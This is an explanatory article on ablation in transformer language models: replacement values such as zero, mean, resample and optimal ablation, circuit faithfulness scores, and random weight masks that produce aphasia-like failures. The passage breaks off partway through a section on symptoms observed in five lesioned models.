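# How ablating model components changes language model behaviour and generalisation

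## What it means to ablate part of a transformer

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. A researcher can disable a part by changing its weights (the numbers set during training) or by overwriting its output while the network runs. Most large language models are transformers, which pass every piece of a text through a stack of similar layers. A component is any part that a researcher can disable, such as a weight matrix, a neuron, an attention head, a feed-forward block or a whole layer.

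Ablation comes from the study of brains. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and watched which abilities disappeared, and Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke studied patients with brain damage to connect regions of the brain with particular losses of language. Researchers later applied the same method to small neural networks that modelled mental abilities. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice (1991) trained a network to map spellings to meanings and then lesioned it. Plaut and Shallice (1993) recount in *Deep Dyslexia* that the damaged network made both visual and semantic errors, as do people with that reading disorder, who may read "river" as "ocean". Neuropsychologists had often taken crossed deficits, in which one injury spares what another destroys and the reverse, as a sign of separate modules. Plaut and Shallice's own lesions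 showed that graded damage can produce such deficits in a network without separate modules, as Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) note in reviewing this work in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. Engineers removed parts of networks to make them smaller. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Yann LeCun and colleagues deleted the weights whose removal they estimated would raise a network's error least.

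### From a token to a prediction

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example of finding where a model stores the answer "Rome". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a row of *d* numbers for each token in an embedding matrix. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) gives *d* as 2,048 for a Llama model with about a billion parameters. This row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention head and feed-forward block adds its output. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position, which here is the position of the token "in". The Llama model has sixteen layers, and each changes the stream twice, once with an attention block and once with a feed-forward block.

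Before either block receives the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. The usual form in current models is RMSNorm, which *GatedV* (2026) writes as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where γ is a list of learned scaling factors, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula looks like housekeeping, but it matters for ablation. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so taking away one component's contribution also changes the scale at which later blocks receive everybody else's. Gemma-2, a Google model, normalises the output of each block as well, before adding it to the stream, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) documents. A zero output stays zero under that extra step.

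Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel (32 per layer in Llama 3.2-1B), each with four matrices. The query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query vector *q*, and the key matrix turns the stream at each position up to and including the current one into a key vector *k*. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

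$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where *d<sub>h</sub>* is the width of the head and softmax converts a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head then computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

and adds the result to the stream at position *i*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, from whom this form of the equations comes, treat the four matrices as two pairs. Query and key together settle which positions a head draws on, and value (*W<sub>V</sub>*) and output (*W<sub>O</sub>*) settle what it takes from them and adds to the stream. In the example, some head has to bring information about "Colosseum" over to the position of "in".

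The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. The version that most current models use is SwiGLU, which has three matrices. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, give it as

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \left(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\right)W_{\text{down}}$$

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones, so the gate matrix controls how much of each entry of the up matrix's output gets through. In the Llama model, the expression in the large brackets has 8,192 entries, called neurons. Each neuron's value multiplies one fixed row of the down matrix, and the block adds the sum of the scaled rows to the stream.

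After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, apart from the normalisation. Each component therefore has a direct effect on the output, which passes through no later component. It can also affect the output indirectly by changing the input of later blocks.

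### Removing a part

In the Llama model, these removals differ greatly in size. A single weight in the gate matrix is one of about 16.8 million. Disabling a neuron removes 6,144 weights, a column each of the gate and up matrices and a row of the down matrix. An attention head has 262,144 weights in the query and output matrices alone, a feed-forward block has about 50 million, and a whole layer has over 60 million. Even without a whole layer, the model still computes an output, though not necessarily a useful one, because the residual stream passes the missing layer unchanged.

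A researcher can ablate any of these parts by editing weights or by overwriting activations, the values the network computes as it runs. A weight edit affects every input, at every position and for every word the model generates, whereas overwriting an activation affects only one run and can be limited to a single position. The two methods are sometimes equivalent. For example, setting a head's share of the output matrix to zero has the same effect as overwriting the head's output with zero at every position in every run. Partial damage to a matrix has no such equivalent. If a feed-forward block loses half the weights in its gate matrix, its output still depends on its input, but through a different function, so no single replacement value can reproduce the effect.

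Activation patching overwrites an internal activation in one run of a model with a value from another run. In the procedure Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the output of one feed-forward block with the saved one, and measures how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", repeating this for each block in turn. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives a more formal definition, in which the model computes everything before the chosen component as usual, substitutes the new value there and computes the rest from it.

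Patching can test a narrower question than zeroing can. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode that the text is English, that it concerns a certain landmark and that a location should come next. Zeroing a component may disrupt any of this information, whereas a patch from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark. A patch from the Italian version of the sentence would change the language instead. Patching from an altered prompt into the original shows which activations the behaviour needs, while patching from the original into the altered prompt shows which are enough to restore it. Terms overlap in the literature. An ablation that takes its replacement value from another input is also an activation patch, and many papers call it "resample ablation".

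Zeroing and patching can disagree about which components matter. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows this for an idealised network in which every component adds a term to a sum and the sign of the sum decides the answer. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on the prompt of interest and +2 on the prompt that supplies the patch. Zeroing either one leaves a sum of −0.5, so the answer stays the same, but patching either one gives +1.5, which flips it. Patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on two prompts, while zeroing measures its whole contribution on one, so a component can look decisive by one test and dispensable by the other even when both experiments are sound.

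The experiments that accompany the theory use small transformers trained on artificial tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in a large model. Khemais also shows that the idealisation fails because the terms are not independent. Removing a head changes the input to the feed-forward block in the same layer through the normalisation between them.

### Measuring the change

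The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over the tokens in a text. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, so a model that spread its probability evenly over three tokens would have a perplexity of 3. The table applies all of them to an invented model with a three-token vocabulary, where "Rome" is correct and the logit difference compares it with "Paris".

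| | Logits: Rome, Paris, London | Probability of Rome | Logit difference | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 3 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Ablation that weakens "Rome" | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| Ablation that strengthens "London" | 4, 1, 4 | 0.49 | 3 | 0.72 | 2.05 |

The second ablation raises cross-entropy more than the first, but it doesn't change the logit difference, because "London" isn't one of the answers compared. The first ablation wouldn't change accuracy, because "Rome" is still the top answer.

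Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and relying most on the logit difference when the measures disagree. Components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream, so it reflects partial contributions. Probability reflects them less evenly, because the same gain of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can improve when a patch merely damages the model. Indiscriminate damage pushes all the logits closer together, which improves the logit difference if the model favoured the wrong answer beforehand.

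### From a drop in performance to a claim about the part

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) summarises the reasoning behind most ablation experiments: researchers remove a head, measure the change in performance and infer whether the task needed the head. Ablation gives better evidence than observing which components are active during a task, since a component can be active without affecting the answer. But the inference has three weak points.

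The replacement value may itself harm performance. If a component outputs nearly the same vector on every input, later layers may have adjusted to that constant during training. Setting the output to zero then removes the constant and lowers performance, even though the component carried no information about the text. A value from another input can instead insert wrong information, as when the Louvre patch promotes "Paris". The share of a measured drop that comes from losing the component, rather than from the replacement, therefore depends on the value chosen.

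Later parts of the network may also compensate for the ablated component, an effect known as self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, so disabling the one that normally produces it changes little. A small drop in performance therefore shows that the model can perform well without the component, but not that the component normally does nothing.

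The remaining weakness is that ablation may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. For example, a page of cipher text is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on English prose. The same terms apply separately to internal states, which are compared with natural states, the activations the model produces on ordinary input without intervention.

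When an ablated model reads an ordinary sentence, its input can be in-distribution while its internal state is out-of-distribution. Suppose that two activations always rise and fall together, so that training only ever produced the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Overwriting the second activation with its value from another run can yield (1, −1). Each value is normal on its own, but the later layers never received this pair during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that replacing an output with zero is also typically out-of-distribution, unless layers were randomly switched off during training. When an ablated model generates text, its inputs can become out-of-distribution too, because each garbled word is added to the text it continues from.

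Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that causal experiments on networks rest on the assumption that the states they create are realistic for the model, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. In their view, whether a departure from natural states invalidates a result depends on what the experimenter claims. Roll and colleagues, who lesion weight matrices in five language models, limit their claim for this reason. They treat the outcome as a controlled stress test of the model and do not infer a component's normal function from the symptoms of damaging it.

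## What value replaces a removed component

A researcher who overwrites a component's output must choose a replacement value, and that choice can change the measured damage severalfold. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half. Replacing its output with zero gives the later layers a value that the component never produced in training. The component never produced the mean, 5, either, but 5 is close to both values it did produce. A 4 or 6 taken from another prompt is a value the component does produce, but it may be inconsistent with the other components' outputs on the current prompt.

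In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson put these choices into a common notation. Write *A*(*x*) for the component's output on prompt *x*, *M*(*x*) for the intact model's prediction, and *M<sub>A</sub>*(*x*, *a*) for the prediction with the value *a* in place of the component's output. The cost of the ablation is the ablation loss gap,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

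where 𝔼 is an average over the prompts *X* of one task, 𝒟 is the distribution those prompts come from and ℒ is a loss. Li and Janson mostly use KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The comparison is with the intact model's own prediction, so an ablation that happened to improve the model's answers would still count as a change. The methods differ only in how they choose *a*.

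| Method | Replacement value *a* | What remains of the prompt in *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | 𝔼[*A*(*X′*)], the average over the task's prompts | Nothing |
| Resample | *A*(*X′*), where *X′* is an independent random prompt | Nothing |
| Gaussian noise | *A*(*x*) + *Z*, where *Z* is random noise | Part |
| Counterfactual | *A*(π(*x*)), where π(*x*) is an altered copy of *x* | Part |
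| Counterfactual mean | 𝔼[*A*(π(*X′*))] | Nothing |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the smallest Δ | Nothing |

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) introduce peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replace each activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin, which is roughly the neuron's most common value.

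### What each value removes

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt, and partial if it still depends on the prompt. Even a total ablation only has to remove what distinguishes one prompt in the set from another. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split an attention head's output into an average over prompts and a deviation that varies with the prompt:

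$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

In the example above, μ is 5 and δ is −1 or +1. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ. If every prompt calls for a name as the next word, μ may carry the information that a name should follow, and mean ablation preserves it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) consider this an advantage of mean and resample ablation for studying a narrow task, because the model's general grammar processing stays intact. Because μ depends on which prompts are averaged, mean ablation is defined only once the researcher specifies them.

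Mean ablation also depends on which positions are averaged together. Li and Janson's prompts varied in length, so averaging each position separately would have left only one value at the last position of the longest prompt, and that value would have identified the prompt. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. When using zero ablation, they did not zero the first position of each prompt, which always holds the same padding token. Attention heads may attend to that token when nothing else in the text is relevant, so it behaves more like part of the architecture than part of the input.

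Gaussian noise blurs information without completely removing it. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 1, a later layer that treats any value below 5 as a 4 would still be right 84% of the time. Researchers usually add the noise earlier in the model, to the embeddings of important tokens such as "Colosseum". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines a version of this method in which the noise has three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Researchers then restore one component at a time to its value from the clean run and measure how much of the original answer returns.

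A counterfactual value comes from a prompt that matches the original except for the information under study, as with the Louvre and Colosseum prompts in the previous section. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this over other ablations in most situations, and advise trying several altered prompts. But the two prompts need to line up token by token. Li and Janson give an example of two that don't, "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". Every word after "not" sits one place later, so patching from the second prompt into the first would replace the activation for "city" with the one for "a". For tasks such as following directions, where the order of sentences matters, there may be no suitable pair.

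### The example in numbers

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, a later layer passes that number on unchanged, and the loss is the squared difference between the layer's outputs with and without the ablation. Replacing the component's output with zero gives an error of 4 or 6, for an average loss of 26. Replacing it with the mean, 5, always gives an error of 1, for a loss of 1. Replacing it with the component's output on a randomly chosen input gives the correct number half the time and an error of 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 2.

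Now suppose the later layer instead computes the number's distance from 5. Both natural values give the same result, 1, so this layer gets no information about the prompt from the component, and a fair measure of the component's importance would be zero.

| Replacement | Loss if the later layer passes the number on | Loss if it computes the distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 16 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
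| Resampled 4 or 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 (at 5) | 0 (at 4 or 6) |

In the right-hand column, all the damage under zero and mean ablation comes from the replacement value. The mean is well suited to the situation in the left-hand column. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the network is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared distance. Transformers are far from linear, so an average of natural activations is not guaranteed to work as a neutral value.

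Resampling does well in the right-hand column because the component acts alone. If a second component always output the same number as the first, resampling only the first would produce a mismatched pair half the time, like (1, −1) in the previous section.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement value into two effects, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that the component carried and later layers would have used, and it is the only one of the two effects that measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the insertion of information that isn't true of the prompt. It can cause the model to treat the prompt as if it were a different one or, if the inserted information conflicts with what other components supply, to process it in a way it never processed any training input.

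Replacing a component's value can insert false information as well as remove the original information. For example, a classifier might have two possible inputs and rely on one component to tell them apart. If the information is removed and the rest of the network handles its absence sensibly, the classifier gives each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence from its original, certain answer is log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so all of the additional loss comes from the false information that the second one inserts.

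This split differs from the one between natural and unnatural states. The value of any one neuron in a layer is usually almost determined by the others, so by a strict standard nearly every internal intervention creates a combination of values that the model never produces by itself. Li and Janson do not count such a combination as spoofing if the later layers respond to it as they would have to the original. Conversely, a resampled value can make the model treat a prompt as a different one even when the resulting state is natural.

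### The optimal constant

Since every total ablation removes all information about the prompt, Li and Janson reason that any difference in damage between two of them must come from spoofing. They therefore look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

The proof that no total ablation can have a smaller loss gap is short. Let *g*(*a*) be the average loss over prompts when the replacement value is the constant *a*. Any total ablation draws its value *V* from some distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt (for zero and mean ablation, *V* is always the same). Because *V* and the prompt are independent, the loss gap is the average of *g* over the possible values of *V*, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

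$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_V\,[g(V)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The argument fails for partial ablations, whose replacement values vary with the prompt. A counterfactual value may still contain useful information about the prompt, so its gap can be smaller than the optimal value's.

No formula gives *a*\* in a real transformer, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. The result is approximate, so the gap they report may be slightly larger than the true minimum. Some spoofing can also remain. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, every possible replacement value also conveys something specific, so no constant is neutral across prompts.

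### The indirect-object task

Li and Janson tested the method on a task that Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this well. For counterfactual ablation, the altered prompt keeps the same wording but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so no name is the right answer.

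They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and twelve feed-forward blocks in turn, with each of six replacement values.

| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
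| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, although both remove all information about the prompt. By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounts for about 89% of that component's loss gap under zero ablation, compared with 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resampling. Resampling does more damage than the mean, even though each resampled value is one the component produces on a real prompt. The prompts come from several sentence templates, so a value from another prompt often belongs to a different word in a different sentence.

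The rank correlations compare the order of the components, not the size of the gaps. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because they consider it the best earlier measure of deletion when a good altered prompt exists. Zeroing reproduces its ranking poorly. Mean and resample ablation do much better, so an older list of important heads based on either of them may have the order roughly right but greatly overstate how much each head matters. A list based on zeroing is less reliable, since a component may rank near the top because zero is an unsuitable replacement value. But the test covers one narrow task in one small model, and counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth. Its average gap, in the last column, is more than eight times the average optimal gap, even though the two are close for the median component. For a minority of components, counterfactual ablation must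 therefore do far more damage than replacement with the best constant.

The procedure selects the fitted constant for low loss, but nothing in the formula keeps it near values that the component naturally produces. Li and Janson restrict the constant for an attention head to directions in which that head can write, which rules out some impossible values but not all of them. They also concede that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for a complex task, since a model would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms for it, but the self-repair described in the previous section shows that models do contain backups. A small optimal gap therefore shows that some constant can stand in for the component on these prompts, but not that the model still reaches its answer in the usual way.

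### Circuit scores

The choice has larger consequences when researchers ablate many components together. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly suffices for some task. To test one, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the indirect-object task and scored its faithfulness as

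$$\frac{\text{logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated}}{\text{logit difference of the intact model}} \times 100$$

where the logit difference compares the correct name with the other name in the prompt. They used mean values from the prompts with unrelated names and obtained 87%.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. When they ablated whole components, resampled values gave systematically lower scores than means. Ablating single connections between components gave much higher scores, and ablating at every token position, instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies, gave lower ones. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, to above 100%. The replacement value accounts for only part of that range. Still, with mean ablation the score rose steadily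 with the number of prompts averaged, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per sentence template.

The choice of replacement value can change which circuit a method identifies, as well as skew its score. Miller and colleagues show this using tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so that the correct circuit is known. One of these transformers outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head supplies each token's position, which the calculation needs but which is identical for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an exact copy, so the connection looks dispensable, whereas zeroing removes the information and makes the connection look essential. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and penalised three search algorithms that used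 resampling. When Miller and colleagues adapted the algorithms to ablate single connections and scored them against the circuit that resampling implies, all three recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that choosing the replacement value is part of defining the task. A researcher should use zero if the indirect-object circuit is meant to include whatever determines that the next word is a name, and the mean if it is meant to include only the mechanism that selects the right name. This is persuasive for the compiled models, where zero ablation removes a constant known to be useful. In a trained model, zero ablation also causes spoofing, so a component that matters only under zero ablation may be supplying a useful constant, or later layers may be responding badly to its absence.

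Li and Janson searched for circuits under four replacement values and found that the optimal constant made small circuits look far more capable. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections left intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss gap 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They also compared Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit with the best circuits found by search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had gaps 84–85% lower. Li and Janson think this favours their method, because the hand-built circuit is based on a detailed understanding of the model and ought to score well. Their argument depends on the hand-built circuit being right, and its builders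 evaluated it with mean ablation. A constant fitted for low loss could also improve an incomplete circuit's score by compensating for the missing parts.

Noise also changes which components stand out. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts, either by adding noise or by substituting the other name, which yields an ordinary prompt with the opposite answer. They then restored one attention head at a time. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the task includes four heads that direct attention away from the repeated name and two that detect the repetition. Measured by the probability of the correct name, substitution identified three of the four attention-directing heads and neither of the repetition detectors, while noise identified two of the four and one detector. Under noise, another head appeared harmful, although it helps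 on ordinary prompts.

Zhang and Nanda suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Name substitution kept this pattern with the names' roles swapped, but noise split the attention, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the four heads that normally guide the copying recovered the whole logit difference after name substitution, but only about half of it after noise.

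The direction of the distortion varies. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise made the feed-forward blocks in the early-middle layers look two to five times as important as token substitution did. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token substitution gave a sharper peak across layers than noise did. Li and Janson, using the same recall task and model as the first comparison, replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant and found sharper peaks than with noise. With the constant, restoring the attention blocks of layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% under noise.

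### When the choice matters little

If a component's natural outputs cluster symmetrically around zero, then zero, the mean and the most common value nearly coincide. Pochinkov and colleagues found this pattern in most of the attention neurons they examined. An attention neuron is a single entry of a head's output before the output matrix. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons, in steps of 10%, in three language models and an image classifier, replacing the neurons' outputs with each of these three values. With half the neurons ablated, the image classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to between 48% and 49% for all three values, and the choice of neurons mattered more than the choice of value. In Mistral 7B, a language model, accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with the most common value, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero.

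Resampling was the exception, leaving Mistral with 18–27%. But Pochinkov and colleagues took their resampled values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is harsher than taking them from a similar prompt. Resampling does relatively little damage in a second task that Li and Janson studied, where GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the prompts share one template, so a resampled value comes from the same place in a nearly identical sentence.

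Constants that give similar results at moderate damage diverge at severe damage. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, the three constants gave similar results until about 75% of the attention neurons were removed. At 90%, accuracy was 11% with zero and 6% with the peak value, although the peak value had done better than zero at 50%.

### Zero ablation in recent studies

Researchers still use zero ablation despite these results, partly because the alternatives need a well-defined set of prompts. Park and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and looked for attention heads that become active only after training for this kind of reasoning. Their problems vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, so it is unclear which prompts to average over. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they mean-ablated five of the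 new "reasoning" heads and, separately, five heads from the original model's circuit. Both ablations lowered the score on a mathematics competition benchmark from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation did not separate the two groups, they used zero ablation for the main experiments and cited other 2025 studies that had done the same. They left resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation for future work.

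They take a large drop to show only that performance depends on the heads under complete removal, and the data support this caution. On the same benchmark, zeroing reasoning heads lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing heads from the original model lowered it to 53.0. If the reasoning heads had a special role, zeroing them should have caused the larger drop. Zeroing a third group, which they had identified on trivia questions, reduced the score to zero on all four benchmarks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the trivia group barely lowered two scores and raised the other two. The collapse in the smaller model could mean that reasoning depends on what those heads compute from the problem, or that later layers depend on a constant the heads always supply. Mean ablation of the trivia heads would help to distinguish these explanations, since it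 keeps the constant. A method's ability to separate groups of heads is therefore a weak reason to prefer it, because the separation may come from the constant or from spoofing.

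## Random masks on weight matrices

A replacement value removes a component's output all at once. To damage a component by degrees, a researcher can instead delete a random share of its weights. Roll and colleagues do this by multiplying a weight matrix *W* entry by entry by a mask *M* of the same shape:

$$\widetilde{W} = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-s)$$

Each entry of *M* is 0 with probability *s*, which deletes the corresponding weight, and 1 otherwise, which keeps it. The severity *s* is therefore the expected fraction of weights deleted. Because the entries are independent, a severity of 0.5 deletes very nearly half the weights in a matrix with millions of them, but a different half in each draw. Roll and colleagues draw one mask and use it for every prompt and every generated word, so the damaged model is a fixed network with one altered matrix, and only the choice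 of mask is random.

### The mean and spread of a masked output

Each entry of the intact matrix's output is a sum of products, *y* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the inputs and the *w<sub>i</sub>* are the weights that connect them to that entry. The mask turns the sum into *ỹ* = Σ *m<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*. Each *m<sub>i</sub>* has mean 1 − *s* and variance *s*(1 − *s*), and independent variances add, so for a fixed input

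$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{y}] = (1-s)\,y, \qquad \text{Var}(\tilde{y}) = s(1-s)\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

where the mean and variance run over all possible masks.

Suppose the products are 2, 1, −1 and 0.5. They add up to 2.5, and their squares add up to 6.25. At severity 0.5, the masked output has a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 0.25 × 6.25, or about 1.56, so its standard deviation is 1.25. The sixteen equally likely masks give outputs between −1 and 3.5, and two of them give a negative number, so a mask can reverse the output's sign as well as weaken it.

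Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off activations, divides the surviving values by 1 − *s* so that the sum keeps its original mean. The table shows how the same rescaling would change the masked output in the example.

| Severity | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after rescaling | Standard deviation after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.875 | 1.08 | 2.5 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
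| 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.08 | 2.5 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

Rescaling brings the mean back to 2.5, but it doubles the standard deviation at severity 0.5 and quadruples it at 0.75. The ratio of mean to standard deviation stays the same, so the output regains its usual size without becoming any more accurate. Roll and colleagues don't rescale, because they want a lesion and rescaling would amplify the weights that survive. Rescaling is also undefined at severity 1, where no weights survive. But an unscaled mask both weakens a signal and corrupts it, and the experiment can't show which of the two caused a change in behaviour.

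The corruption isn't necessarily small in a real matrix, even though each output sums thousands of products. If most of the products share a sign, their sum grows in proportion to their number, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the mask mainly shrinks the output. If positive and negative products largely cancel, the intact sum is only about as large as the square root of the summed squares. Both are 2.5 in the example, so the error at severity 0.5 is as large as the remaining signal.

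### Effects on attention and feed-forward blocks

Shrinking a query or key vector shrinks the attention scores, so the softmax spreads the head's attention more evenly across positions. Suppose a head gives three positions scores of 4, 2 and 0, which the softmax converts into weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A mask of severity 0.5 on the query matrix halves the scores on average, to 2, 1 and 0, which changes the weights to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without changing the ranking of the positions. Masking the key matrix has the same effect. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, two of the three model families that Roll and colleagues lesioned, normalise queries and keys before comparing them, which undoes part of this shrinkage but none of the random error.

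In the feed-forward block, a mask on the gate matrix changes the input to SiLU, which is nonlinear. If a neuron's gate input is −6, SiLU outputs about −0.015 and the neuron is practically off. If the mask halves that input to −3, SiLU outputs about −0.14, so the neuron contributes almost ten times as much. Masks on the value, output, up and down matrices act linearly and, on average, only scale down what the block adds to the residual stream.

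Because these models have no bias terms, zeroing a whole matrix (severity 1) has one of only three effects, whichever of the layer's seven matrices is chosen. Zeroing the query or key matrix makes every attention score zero, so each head averages equally over all available positions. Zeroing the value or output matrix makes the attention block add nothing to the residual stream. Zeroing the gate, up or down matrix makes the feed-forward block add nothing, because SiLU of zero is zero and the block multiplies the gate and up values together. Gate and up lesions, for example, can therefore differ only when the mask is partial.

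### Symptoms in five lesioned models

Roll and colleagues studied five models of about a billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3. They masked one matrix in one layer at a time, at severities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with severity 0 as the intact reference. They gave each lesioned model the same 20 prompts, which involved telling a story, picking the right word, answering a yes-or-no question ("Do you cut grass with an axe?") or repeating a phrase. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and limited each response to 80 tokens.

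The outputs often broke down in recognisable ways. Gemma was asked to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. With the gate matrix deleted from its first layer, it wrote "the" over and over. With a key matrix deleted from layer 12, it repeated "The boy is pushing the girl." With an up matrix deleted from layer 8, it wrote "The girl is the girl. She has a thing."

Roll and colleagues classified such failures with the Text Aphasia Battery, a checklist they had adapted from a clinical test for aphasia, which is language impairment caused by brain damage. It lists 21 symptoms, including repetition loops, drifting off topic, invented words and unclear meaning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each symptom as present or absent in 112,426 outputs from lesioned models. After repeats of the same lesion and prompt were removed, 44,527 outputs remained for the main comparisons.

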